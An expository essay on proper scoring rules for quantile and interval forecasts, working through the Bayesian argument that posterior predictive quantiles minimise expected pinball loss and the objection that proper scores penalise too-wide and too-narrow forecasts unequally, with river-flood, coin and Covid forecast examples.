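# Can a Scoring Rule Reward Honest Reports of Uncertainty When the True Distribution Is Unknown? The Bayesian Argument and Its Limits

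## Scoring a quantile forecast when the true distribution is unknown

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast based on the outcome. Meteorologists devised the first scoring rules to judge weather forecasts. Economists now use them to find out what people believe, and the forecasting sites Good Judgement Open and Metaculus use them to score their users' predictions. Here a score is a loss, so lower is better, though some authors use the opposite convention.

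A scoring rule is proper when a forecaster who knows the distribution of the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting it. Forecasters rarely know it. Suppose an engineer must state the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of a river's peak level next spring. The peak has a 97.5% chance of not exceeding the 97.5% quantile, and a 95% chance of falling between the two quantiles. The engineer has three years of records, which are too few to determine the true distribution of peaks. The question is what a proper score then gives her reason to report.

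### Proper scoring rules

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the term through a forecaster who believes that the outcome follows a distribution Q, and who pays a penalty S(P, y) for reporting P when y occurs. Write S(P, Q) for the average penalty when outcomes follow Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if no report other than Q does as well.

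The oldest example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 so that forecasters could not improve their scores by reporting dishonestly. For a yes-or-no event it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. The plain distance |p − y| is not proper, because she would expect a penalty of 0.42 if she said 70% and 0.30 if she said 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate.

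The inequality holds wherever Q comes from, so Q can be the true distribution of rain or the forecaster's opinion.

Two quantiles specify much less than a whole distribution, so *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) reserves the term "scoring rule" for losses on whole distributions. A loss on a single number is "consistent" for a quantile if reporting that quantile minimises the expected loss. Applying a consistent loss to the corresponding quantile of a forecast distribution gives a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. A loss for the 97.5% quantile, for example, gives the same score to any two distributions that share that quantile, however much they differ elsewhere.

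### The quantile loss and its best report

The standard loss for a quantile at level τ, also called the pinball loss, is

L(q, y) = (y − q)(τ − 1{y ≤ q}),

where q is the report, y the outcome, and 1{y ≤ q} equals 1 if y is at or below q and 0 otherwise. An outcome above the report costs τ per unit of distance. An outcome below it costs 1 − τ per unit. At τ = 0.975, a peak one metre above the stated level costs the engineer 0.975 and a peak one metre below it costs 0.025.

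To find the best report, raise q by a tiny amount and count what changes. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome is at or below q. With that probability the loss grows, at rate 1 − τ. With probability 1 − F(q) the loss shrinks, at rate τ. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

The slope of the expected loss is negative while F(q) is below τ and positive once F(q) is above it, so the expected loss is lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. The minimum falls there because the penalties, 0.975 and 0.025, are unequal; with equal penalties, the best report would be the median.

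Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, proves the same result for a wider family of rules, in which any increasing function may first rescale both the report and the outcome. The engineer's best report would be the same river level whether she worked in metres or in logarithms of metres. Kiefer is interested in paying experts. For example, a bank with too few defaults on record to estimate the default rate for a new type of loan might ask an expert for quantiles instead, and want the expert to answer carefully. F in the proof is then the expert's own distribution, and Kiefer assumes that the expert has one.

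When the outcome's tails are so heavy that its mean is not finite, the expected loss can be infinite for every report. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) avoids this problem by subtracting the loss of reporting zero from the loss of the actual report. The difference is bounded for any given report, and the quantile still minimises its expectation.

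### What a wrong report costs

Since the slope of the expected loss is F(t) − τ at each point t, the cost of missing the best report q* is the area under that slope. For an actual report r,

excess loss = ∫ (F(t) − τ) dt, taken from q* to r.

If r lies below q*, both the integrand and the direction of integration change sign, and the result is again positive or zero.

For example, suppose a river will flood a low road on 0, 1, 2 or 3 days next spring, with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The cumulative probabilities F are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Someone asks for the 75% quantile.

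| Report | Expected loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The best report is 2, where F jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 and so crosses 0.75. Moving from 2 to 3 raises the expected loss by 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05, the slope times one day. Moving from 2 down to 1 raises it by 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and moving on to 0 adds another 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, for a total of 0.90.

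If the forecaster is asked for the median instead, every report from 1 to 2 has the same expected loss of 0.40, because F equals 0.5 from 1 up to 2 and the slope of the expected loss there is zero. All of these reports are medians, so the tie is not a defect of the loss. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, prove an excess-loss formula that covers distributions with jumps and flat stretches, and show that the reports with the lowest expected loss are exactly the τ-quantiles, however many there are.

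For a smooth distribution and a small error, Chen and Li (2025), in *Colorful Pinball*, approximate the excess loss as half the density at q* times the squared error. Density is lower where outcomes are more scattered, so on a river whose peaks vary twice as much, the same 10-centimetre error adds about half as much excess loss. For a given error in level, excess loss grows with the density, but the squared error in probability, (F(r) − τ)², grows with the square of the density. Two forecasters with equal excess losses can therefore be off by different amounts in how often the river exceeds their stated level.

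### From two quantiles to an interval

The engineer's two quantiles form a 95% interval from l to u, which leaves a probability of α = 0.05 outside it, half on each side. The usual score for such an interval, called the interval score or Winkler score, is the width u − l plus 2/α times any distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. With α = 0.05, each metre outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 metres of width.

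The average quantile loss at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2 is always α/4 times the interval score. If the outcome y falls inside the interval, the loss is (α/2)(y − l) on the lower quantile and (α/2)(u − y) on the upper one, so their average is (α/4)(u − l). If y lies a distance d above u, the average is (α/4)(u − l) + d/2, which equals α/4 times (u − l) + (2/α)d. The same holds by symmetry when y is below l. For example, with α = 0.05, an interval from 3 to 7 metres and a peak of 8 metres, the interval score is 4 + 40 = 44. The two quantile losses are 0.125 and 0.975, and their average is 0.55, which equals 44 × 0.0125.

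The constant doesn't change the ranking of forecasts, and whatever holds for one score holds for the other. The caveat about ties also applies. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) points out that a distribution has several correct equal-tailed intervals unless both of its quantiles are single points.

### What the engineer knows after three springs

Suppose yearly peaks follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation that the engineer knows is 1 metre. Based on similar rivers, she thinks θ is around 5 metres. Her prior, the probabilities she gives to θ before she looks at the records, is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The three recorded peaks average exactly 5, so her posterior, the updated probabilities for θ, is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5.

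A plug-in forecast uses the best estimate, θ = 5, as if it were the true value, which gives quantiles of 3.04 and 6.96 metres. The posterior predictive distribution is instead the average of the distributions of next year's peak for every possible θ, each weighted by the posterior probability of that θ. Here it is normal with mean 5 and variance 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so its quantiles are 2.81 and 7.19 metres.

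The two variances in that sum have names. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that would remain if θ were known: 1 metre, however long the records. Epistemic uncertainty is the doubt about θ itself, 0.5 metres, and more data would reduce it. After 99 years of records it would be down to 0.1, and the predictive interval would be only a centimetre wider on each side than the plug-in one. Total predictive uncertainty is both together, as they bear on the next peak. (The border between the two depends on what the engineer measures. If she starts recording snow depth upstream, some of what had been aleatoric becomes predictable.)

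With three years of data the two forecasts differ modestly, but the difference can be much larger. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for combining the two kinds of uncertainty in prediction intervals, gives the example of an outcome with noise of standard deviation 1 and a posterior for its mean with standard deviation 10. The posterior predictive interval then extends 19.7 to either side of its centre, compared with 1.96 for the plug-in interval.

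### Three standards for a truthful report

Which of these intervals is truthful? That depends on what the report has to match.

Under the *belief standard*, a report is truthful if it states the quantiles of the forecaster's own distribution for the outcome. For the engineer, these are the posterior predictive quantiles, which reflect both her beliefs about θ and the yearly variation. The plug-in forecast fails this standard because it treats θ as exactly 5, which she does not believe.

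Under the *coverage standard*, a 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time over many forecasts. Under the *true-quantile standard*, the stated numbers should equal the quantiles of the distribution that generates the outcome, given the information the forecaster has. That distribution is different for an engineer who has measured the snow than for one who has not. Waghmare and Ziegel show that under a proper score, the best report is the distribution conditional on the forecaster's information.

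If the engineer knew that θ was 6, her honest report would be 4.04 and 7.96 and it would pass on all counts. She does not know it. Suppose θ is 6 all the same:

| Report | 2.5% quantile | 97.5% quantile | What it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | 2.81 | 7.19 | Her belief |
| Average of the records ± 2.26 | 2.74 | 7.26 | 95% coverage, whatever θ is |
| Quantiles of the true distribution | 4.04 | 7.96 | The truth |
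| Plug-in | 3.04 | 6.96 | None of the three |

The second row widens the interval just enough to allow for the sampling error of a three-year average. It uses no prior, and over repeated sets of three records and a new peak, it covers the new peak 95% of the time on any river of this kind. The average of the records plus or minus 1.96 covers it 91% of the time. The posterior predictive interval has 95% coverage on average over rivers whose means follow the prior, but on a river with a mean of 8 metres its coverage would be only about 90%. The engineer could report the true quantiles only by luck.

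Anyone can check coverage by counting, but it is also the easiest standard for a bad forecast to meet. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, note that errors in different circumstances can cancel, so that overall coverage is correct even though the intervals are plainly wrong case by case. All the misses can also fall on the same side of the intervals.

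Azizi and colleagues give an example where even a forecaster with full knowledge can go wrong this way. Half of the outcomes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the other half between −2 and 2, and the forecaster knows which kind is coming. The true 90% intervals run from −0.9 to 0.9 and from −1.8 to 1.8, with an average width of 2.7. Intervals from −1 to 1 and from −1.6 to 1.6 cover 100% and 80% of their outcomes, which is still 90% overall, but their average width is 2.6. A judge who looked for correct coverage and then for the narrowest intervals would prefer these false intervals. The interval score ranks the true ones as better, with an expected value of 2.85 against 3.00 for the false ones.

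Much of the disagreement over scoring under incomplete information comes from judging reports by different standards. Azizi and colleagues judge them against the forecaster's belief. By that standard, the posterior predictive quantiles have the best expected score, and the width that epistemic uncertainty adds is honest. They are replying to Buchweitz and colleagues (2025), who showed that some proper scores penalise overestimates and underestimates unequally. Measured against the true distribution, a report that leans towards the error with the smaller penalty is biased, which is why it is criticised as hedging. Judging reports by coverage leads instead to methods such as conformal prediction, which adjust intervals on held-out data until they contain the outcome often enough and do not require a prior.

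The complaint that a score cannot elicit everything a forecaster is unsure of does not follow from any of the three, because it requires more than they do. An engineer who knew that the mean was 5 and the standard deviation was 1.118 would have no epistemic uncertainty, but she would also report 2.81 and 7.19, and she would be just as truthful about her belief.

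## The Bayesian argument: the best report is a posterior predictive quantile

The engineer's posterior predictive quantiles, 2.81 and 7.19 metres, summarize what she believes about next spring's peak. Azizi and colleagues claim that, given a prior and some data, no report has a lower expected quantile loss than the posterior predictive quantiles. If they are right, a forecaster who only wants a good score has a reason to account for her uncertainty about θ, even though nobody asked her about θ.

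They give the result in a few lines. Written out, it takes four steps.

### The proof

The first step is to condition on the data and the prior. The engineer's model gives a cumulative distribution function F_θ for the next peak for every possible θ. Bayes' theorem combines her prior on θ with her records D into a posterior, Π(θ | D). From here on D stays fixed. Her report q may depend on D but not on θ, which she doesn't know. This step assumes that her opinion about θ is definite enough to write down as a prior, and that she gives no probability to distributions outside the model.

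Step 2: average the expected loss over the posterior. For a given θ, the report q has expected loss

R(q, θ) = ∫ L(q, y) dF_θ(y).

She doesn't know which θ applies, so she averages R(q, θ) over the posterior, which gives ∫ R(q, θ) dΠ(θ | D). This step assumes that the next peak is independent of past peaks given θ. It also assumes that she wants to minimize her average loss rather than, say, protect against a very bad score.

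Step 3: exchange the order of averaging. Step 2 averages over outcomes first and over θ second. Averaging over θ first gives

∫ R(q, θ) dΠ(θ | D) = ∫ L(q, y) dG(y), where G(y) = ∫ F_θ(y) dΠ(θ | D).

G is the posterior predictive distribution. Because the quantile loss is never negative, we can always exchange the order of integration, by Tonelli's theorem. Both sides can still be infinite, even when every F_θ has a finite mean, because a heavy-tailed posterior for θ gives G heavy tails too. As before, subtracting the loss of reporting zero avoids this problem.

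In step 4, we apply the minimiser condition to G, which requires no new assumption. G does not depend on θ, so we only need to report one quantile of one distribution. As before, the best report is the τ-quantile, the point q where G(q) = τ.

Steps 2 to 4 are valid for any probabilities for θ, whatever their source. The theorem therefore identifies the best report given the forecaster's probabilities, but does not establish whether those probabilities are any good. If the forecaster's prior is bad, the report that is best under it may still do badly.

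Azizi and colleagues state the result for forecasts that depend on an input, such as the depth of snow upstream, and the proof applies to each input separately. Suppose the engineer's posterior for the mean peak has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres at snow depths she has often seen, and 2 metres at depths she has hardly ever seen. If the yearly variation has a standard deviation of 1 metre, her best 95% interval extends 2.19 metres either side at the familiar depths and 4.38 metres at the unfamiliar ones.

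### Averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles

G(q) is the average of the probabilities F_θ(q) over θ, and the best report is a quantile of G. Finding the quantile for each θ and then averaging those quantiles generally gives a different answer.

Suppose the engineer has narrowed θ down to 4 or 6 metres and thinks the two equally likely. The 97.5% quantile is 5.96 if θ is 4 and 7.96 if θ is 6, so the average quantile is 6.96. But the chance of a peak above 6.96 is 0.15% if θ is 4 and 16.9% if θ is 6. The overall chance is therefore 8.5%, far more than the 2.5% that a 97.5% quantile allows. It falls to 2.5% at a level of 7.65.

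Raising her report from 6.96 to 7.65 increases her expected loss by 0.017 if θ is 4 and reduces it by 0.052 if θ is 6. The reduction is larger because the scoring rule penalizes a report that is too low much more than one that is too high.

### When most of the uncertainty is about θ

The two kinds of average differ much more in Azizi and colleagues' example, where the noise has standard deviation 1 and the posterior for θ has standard deviation 10. If both are normal and the posterior is centred on 0, the predictive variance is 101 and the best report for the 97.5% quantile is 1.96 × √101, or about 19.7.

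The plug-in quantile is the estimate of θ plus 1.96, which is 1.96 when the estimate is 0. Given θ, the true quantile is θ + 1.96, and its posterior mean and median are also 1.96. All three alternatives therefore give the same number, whether the posterior standard deviation of θ is 10 or 1,000.

To compare the scores we need the expected quantile loss when the outcome Y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Multiplying out the loss gives

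E L(q, Y) = τ(E Y − q) − E[(Y − q) 1{Y ≤ q}].

E Y is zero. For a normal outcome, the average of Y 1{Y ≤ q} is −sφ(q/s), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the corresponding cumulative distribution. So

E L(q, Y) = q(Φ(q/s) − τ) + sφ(q/s).

At the best report Φ(q/s) = τ, the first term vanishes, and the loss is proportional to s. With s = √101 and τ = 0.975:

| Report for the 97.5% quantile | Value | Expected loss |
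|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive quantile | 19.70 | 0.587 |
| Plug-in quantile | 1.96 | 3.154 |
| Posterior mean or median of the quantile | 1.96 | 3.154 |
| 97.5% quantile of θ, plus 1.96 | 21.56 | 0.596 |

The last row is what an over-careful forecaster might do, taking a pessimistic value of θ and then adding the full margin for noise on top. It scores slightly worse than the predictive quantile, so the loss does not simply reward the wider report. (CLEAR, Azizi and colleagues' own method, also adds a margin for noise to a margin for ignorance, but it first multiplies each by a factor tuned on held-out data.)

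The forecaster should expect outcomes above 1.96 about 42% of the time, rather than 2.5%. The plug-in interval, from −1.96 to 1.96, is labeled 95% but has only a 15% chance of containing the outcome. The wide interval has an interval score of 47, with 39.4 from its width and 7.6 from expected misses. The narrow one has a score of 252, with 3.9 from width and 248 from expected misses.

### Biased for what?

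Buchweitz and colleagues object that unequal penalties bias the report. Azizi and colleagues "fully agree" that minimising the quantile loss gives a biased estimate of aleatoric uncertainty alone. In the example, an interval that accounts only for the noise would be 3.92 wide, while the best report is 39.4 wide. But they answer that the report estimates total predictive uncertainty, and that any good estimate of the total has to be too large as an estimate of one part.

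I think this is right, and asking the same forecaster a different question shows why. Suppose we ask for her best guess at the true 97.5% quantile, θ + 1.96, and penalise her by the square of her error. She should now say 1.96, which has an expected squared error of 100, compared with 415 for 19.7. So 19.7 is a poor estimate of the true quantile, but it is the best available statement of a level that the next outcome has a 97.5% chance of not exceeding. Both answers follow from the same beliefs, and she can give both honestly.

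The difference disappears for the probability of a fixed event. *On Bayesian Estimation of Densities and Sampling Distributions* (2020) relies on the well-known result that the posterior predictive probability of an event is also the best estimate, under squared error, of the event's true probability. If the engineer must state the chance of a peak above 7 metres, the question about the river and the question about next spring have the same answer. The answers differ for quantiles because a quantile is found by inverting the distribution rather than by taking an average.

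The asymmetry of the loss makes the report depend on how unsure the forecaster is of θ, but it does not create that uncertainty. Azizi and colleagues also say that the asymmetry "faithfully captures epistemic uncertainty", which therefore needs some qualification. At τ = 0.5 the penalties are equal, and the best report in their example is 0, the same as the plug-in report, however unsure she is. At τ = 0.975 the same uncertainty moves the report by almost 18. If she knew θ, the penalties at τ = 0.975 would lead her to report θ + 1.96.

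Averaging over the posterior also does not always widen an interval. Suppose the engineer knows that the mean peak is 5 metres but thinks the standard deviation is either 0.1 or 1.9, with equal probability. A plug-in forecast that uses the average standard deviation, 1, gives a 50% interval of 5 ± 0.67 and a 95% interval of 5 ± 1.96. The posterior predictive intervals are 5 ± 0.18 and 5 ± 3.13. Her doubt about the spread makes the 95% interval wider and the 50% interval much narrower, and both changes lower her expected quantile loss. The theorem supports reporting the quantile of G, which is often but not always further from the centre than the plug-in quantile.

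### Shopkeepers, geologists and coin flips

None of this is new, and the older versions make some of the assumptions easier to see.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, introduce estimation through a shopkeeper who must decide how much to stock before knowing the demand. They argue that using an estimate as if it were the true value is formally the same problem, because in both cases the gap between the chosen number and the true one causes a loss. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs the shopkeeper 3 and each unsold unit costs 1. Her loss is then four times the quantile loss (still sometimes called the newsvendor loss) at τ = 0.75, so she should stock the 75% quantile of demand. If she has only a few weeks of sales data, she should use the 75% quantile of her posterior predictive distribution.

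Steps 1 and 2 of the proof are what Raiffa and Schlaifer call terminal analysis, which takes the data as given, computes the expected utility of every act under the posterior, and chooses the best. They prove that a decision maker who chooses in advance an act for every possible data set ends up acting the same way. So reporting the posterior predictive quantile is also the rule with the lowest expected loss, averaged over the prior, before any records come in.

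Their value of perfect information measures how much the forecaster's ignorance adds to her expected loss. In the example with standard deviation 10, she would expect a loss of 0.058 on the 97.5% quantile if she knew θ, and at least 0.587 if she didn't. Learning θ would therefore reduce her expected loss by 0.529, or nine-tenths. An honest report doesn't remove that extra loss. It only avoids the further 2.57 she would expect to lose by reporting 1.96.

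Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities takes the point of view of the person asking for them. Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on the paper's last section, quotes it at length. Savage treats every proper scoring rule as a share in a business. Suppose geologists own a small part of an oil company and know that its managers will act on whatever probabilities they announce. The geologists have no incentive to announce probabilities they don't believe, because they would expect the company to make worse decisions as a result. An ideal subject therefore gives the same answers under every proper scoring rule, and the choice between rules matters only because real people are not ideal. For instance, very large payments can distort the answers of people who dislike risk.

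On this view, as Sono explains it, there is ultimately no fixed but unknown true probability for the forecaster to match, only her own. The problem of the unknown true distribution then largely goes away, because the forecaster has the probability she needs to report. Savage did not think she could identify it easily, though. He called vagueness "a major obstacle" and recommended practice with scoring rules to help people work out what they believe.

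Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a person can use a prior over θ even if there is no true distribution. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) restate his theorem in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*. Suppose a person assigns probabilities to an endless sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, and the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their probability. Her probabilities are then exactly those she would have if some θ came from a particular distribution and each outcome were an independent "yes" with probability θ. She can therefore use θ to compute G without believing that θ exists, and step 4 uses only G.

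### Does the plug-in forecast lose whatever the truth is?

The proof compares reports on average over the posterior. The argument would be much stronger if the posterior predictive report did better for every value of θ, because then nobody could object that the result depends on the prior.

For a single data set this cannot be true in general, since the estimate may happen to be right. In the example with standard deviation 10, the average quantile loss at the two ends of each interval depends on θ as follows:

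| True θ | Posterior predictive interval | Plug-in interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 4.07 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 9.07 |
| Average over the posterior | 0.59 | 3.15 |

The narrow plug-in interval does better than the wide one if θ is within about 2.7 of zero, and the forecaster gives that a 21% chance. She should still report the wide interval, because the narrow one does much worse when θ is outside that range, and its advantage inside the range is small by comparison.

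A claim about every θ can hold only if we also average over the data sets that θ might produce. Polson and Zantedeschi make such a claim in a paper on martingale posteriors, a recent approach that replaces the usual prior and likelihood with a condition on how estimates may change as data arrive. They consider a forecaster who must give joint probabilities for the next k yes-or-no outcomes. When k = 1, the posterior predictive and plug-in forecasts give the same probability of a "yes", the posterior mean of θ. For longer runs the forecasts differ. For example, if four components each fail with a probability of exactly 0.1, all four fail together with probability 0.0001. If their shared failure probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, its mean is still 0.1, but the chance of four failures is 0.00065.

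Their proposition is that for k of at least 2, any strictly proper score, and a prior that gives positive probability to every part of the range from 0 to 1, the plug-in forecast has a strictly higher expected loss than the Bayesian forecast for every θ strictly between 0 and 1. The proof does not establish this. It starts from the correct premise that the posterior predictive distribution has the best expected score when the outcomes follow that distribution. It then averages over data sets generated by a fixed θ and keeps the inequality. But if θ is fixed, the next outcomes follow θ instead, and strict propriety no longer implies that the Bayesian forecast scores better. The argument does prove the result averaged over the prior, which is the analogue of steps 1 to 4.

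A coin example shows that the stronger claim is false. Suppose the probability of heads, θ, has a uniform prior, and we must forecast two flips before seeing any data. The posterior mean is 1/2, so the plug-in forecast gives each of the four possible sequences probability 1/4. The Bayesian forecast gives 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each mixed sequence. If the coin is fair, the plug-in forecast is the true distribution, so every other forecast has a worse expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule.

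With the Brier score summed over the four sequences, the plug-in forecast always scores 0.75. The Bayesian forecast has an expected score of 0.722 averaged over the prior, but 0.778 if the coin is fair. It does worse than the plug-in forecast for every θ between about 0.30 and 0.70. The claim still fails after one observed flip. For a fair coin, the excess Brier loss is then 0.059 for the plug-in forecast and 0.083 for the Bayesian one, whichever way the flip came out.

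In some problems, the Bayesian forecast does have a lower expected loss than the plug-in forecast for every θ. John Aitchison studied predictive distributions in 1975 under the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the density the forecast gave to the outcome. Kuboki (1993) cites this work for the finding that the plug-in forecast often has a higher expected loss for all θ than a predictive distribution based on a vague prior.

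The engineer's river is an example. Suppose she has n records and a flat prior, which treats all values of θ alike. The plug-in forecast is normal, centred on the average of the records, with variance 1. Its excess log loss is half the squared error of that average, which averages 1/(2n) over repeated data sets. The posterior predictive forecast has the same centre but variance 1 + 1/n, and its excess log loss averages ½ ln(1 + 1/n). This is smaller for every n, and neither average depends on θ. With three records, the plug-in forecast averages 0.167 and the posterior predictive forecast 0.144. *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss* (2006) includes a proof that the flat-prior forecast is minimax, meaning that no other forecast has a lower worst-case average excess loss over all values of θ.

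The same is true of the quantile loss. Whatever θ is, the next peak minus the average of three records is normal with mean 0 and variance 4/3. The normal formula then gives an expected loss of 0.0675 for reporting the average plus 2.26 metres as the 97.5% quantile, and 0.0703 for reporting the average plus 1.96 metres.

The engineer's actual prior is not flat, but her interval still has a lower expected loss than the plug-in interval for every θ. Both intervals have the same centre, but hers extends 2.19 metres to either side and the plug-in interval extends 1.96. Widening such an interval lowers its expected loss as long as its coverage is below 95%. If θ is 5, coverage reaches 95% at 2.14 metres, so 2.19 is slightly too wide, but the average quantile loss is still 0.0638, compared with 0.0646 at 1.96. For any other θ, the prior biases the centre, so coverage is lower at every width than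 when θ is 5, and the extra 23 centimetres reduce the loss by more.

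## The objection: proper scores penalise errors unequally and can reward hedging

Given the forecaster's probabilities, the posterior predictive quantile minimises expected loss. But a judge comparing published forecasts is unlikely to find one that matches the true distribution, because models are approximations and conditions change after people fit them. The judge is therefore choosing among wrong forecasts, while propriety guarantees only that a correct forecast would have the best expected score.

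Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that many popular proper scores penalise errors of equal size unequally, with some giving a lower loss to forecasts that are too narrow and others to forecasts that are too wide. They then argue that a forecaster who might be wrong can improve her expected score by moving away from her honest opinion. The general worry is older than proper scores. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, begins by complaining that an arbitrary scoring system may not rank the best forecasts highest.

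### Too wide or too narrow

Their theorems are about losses on whole distributions. Three of these matter most here. F is the reported cumulative distribution and f is its density, G and g are the true ones, and y is the outcome.

- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is standard in weather forecasting, is ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx. Its excess loss is ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.
- Quadratic loss, a version of the Brier score for continuous outcomes, is −2f(y) + ∫ f(x)² dx. Its excess loss is ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx.
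- Log loss is −ln f(y). Its excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(g(y)/f(y)) when outcomes follow G.

Suppose the outcome is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two forecasters get the mean right, but one reports a standard deviation of 2 and the other reports 1/2.

| Loss | Excess loss, standard deviation 2 | Excess loss, standard deviation 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
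| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| Quadratic loss | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| Log loss | 0.318 | 0.807 |

The narrow forecast scores better under CRPS, and the wide one scores better under the other two. Under CRPS, the forecaster who reports 2 ties with one who reports 0.32, whose 95% intervals contain only 48% of outcomes. Under log loss, she ties with one who reports 0.62, whose 95% intervals contain 78%.

The CRPS and quadratic results hold for a distribution of any shape. Let G_σ be the distribution of σY when Y follows G, so G_2 is twice as wide as G. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that for every σ above 1, G_σ has a higher expected CRPS but a lower expected quadratic loss than G_{1/σ}.

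### The proof

The proof takes one line given two properties. The first is symmetry. If d(F, G) is the excess loss of reporting F when G is true, then d(F, G) = d(G, F) under both CRPS and quadratic loss, because the excess loss in each case is an integrated squared difference.

The second is what happens when we stretch the forecast and the truth by the same factor σ. Under CRPS, the gap between the two cumulative curves keeps its height but spreads over an axis σ times as long, so the excess loss grows by a factor of σ. Under quadratic loss, the densities also become σ times lower. Their squared difference falls by σ², and after allowing for the longer axis, the excess loss falls by a factor of σ. Write h(σ) for this factor, which is σ for CRPS and 1/σ for quadratic loss. Then

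d(G_σ, G) = d(G, G_σ) = h(σ) d(G_{1/σ}, G).

The first step swaps forecast and truth, and the second shrinks both by a factor of σ. Reporting a width of 2 when the truth is 1 gets the same penalty as reporting 1 when the truth is 2, which is the same mistake as reporting 1/2 when the truth is 1, on a scale twice as large. CRPS therefore penalises a forecast that is twice as wide as it should be exactly twice as much as one that is half as wide as it should be, while quadratic loss penalises it exactly half as much.

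Log loss needs another argument because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, so Buchweitz and colleagues take one family of distributions at a time. They find that log loss favours the wide forecast for normal, exponential, Laplace, gamma and Weibull distributions, the narrow one for the inverse gamma, and neither for the Cauchy.

Log loss doesn't consistently favour forecasts that are too wide or forecasts that are too narrow, because its excess loss doesn't change when the outcomes are relabelled. Suppose a waiting time is exponential. A forecast with twice the true mean has an excess log loss of 0.193, and one with half the true mean has 0.307, so the wide forecast scores better. If the same two forecasts are scored on the reciprocal of the waiting time, which has an inverse gamma distribution, the excess losses are still 0.193 and 0.307. But the forecast that was too wide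 is now too narrow, so the narrow forecast scores better.

### What counts as an equal error

"Equal" here means equal in ratio. Doubling and halving are natural opposites for a standard deviation, which can't fall below zero, but we can also compare errors that differ from the true value by the same amount. If the true standard deviation is 1, a forecaster who reports 1.5 has an excess CRPS of 0.028, and one who reports 0.5 has 0.046, so CRPS favours the wide forecast in this comparison. Buchweitz and colleagues state explicitly that they measure errors on a logarithmic scale, but it is easy to leave out that qualification when repeating the claim that CRPS favours forecasts that are too narrow.

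Changing the score does not remove the problem. Spherical loss, a less common proper score, penalises doubling and halving equally when the mean is right, but in their simulations it could penalise them unequally when the mean was wrong. Another option is to weight CRPS so that some outcomes count more than others. For positive outcomes, weighting each outcome y by 1/y penalises doubling and halving equally, but it penalises errors of location unequally in the two directions, which plain CRPS does not. They prove that only a weight of zero everywhere treats both kinds of error symmetrically.

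### Deaths, sales and temperatures

Real forecasts have the wrong shape as well as the wrong width, so the theorems don't settle what happens in practice. Buchweitz and colleagues looked at three collections of forecasts.

The Covid-19 Forecast Hub gathered weekly predictions of deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead, from dozens of teams. One study compared ten leading teams using forecasts from April 2020 to March 2023. For every state, date and horizon, it ranked the teams that had submitted a forecast, divided each rank by the number of teams, and averaged the results. It did this once with log loss and once with CRPS.

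The four teams with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under log loss than under CRPS, and none ranked lower. The four with the narrowest forecasts ranked 1.75 places higher on average under CRPS than under log loss, and again none ranked lower. OliverWyman-Navigator, a wide forecaster, was fourth under log loss and eighth under CRPS. SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete, a narrow one, was sixth under log loss and second under CRPS. The Hub's ensemble came first under both scores.

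In a second analysis of the same data, they standardised the death counts, gave every forecast a range of different means and variances, and averaged the losses. CRPS again favoured narrow forecasts and log loss wide ones. Log loss also favoured forecasts that were too low over forecasts that were too high by the same amount, which they attribute to the long right tails of the death forecasts. (Their discussion of simulated data gives both of these log-loss preferences the wrong way round. For the right-skewed Laplace distribution they simulate, a forecast one standard deviation too high has an excess log loss of 1.55, and one that is equally too low has 0.78.)

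The M5 Uncertainty Competition asked almost 900 teams for nine quantiles of future retail sales, and its organisers published the forecasts of the best 50. Among the top teams, those with the widest forecasts again did better under log loss, and those with the narrowest did better under CRPS.

These rankings are suggestive, but they don't establish that the wide forecasts were too wide, because a team can have wider forecasts than its rivals and still be overconfident. The two losses also need different inputs. The Covid teams reported 23 quantiles, but log loss needs a density, so the researchers had to interpolate between them and assume exponential tails.

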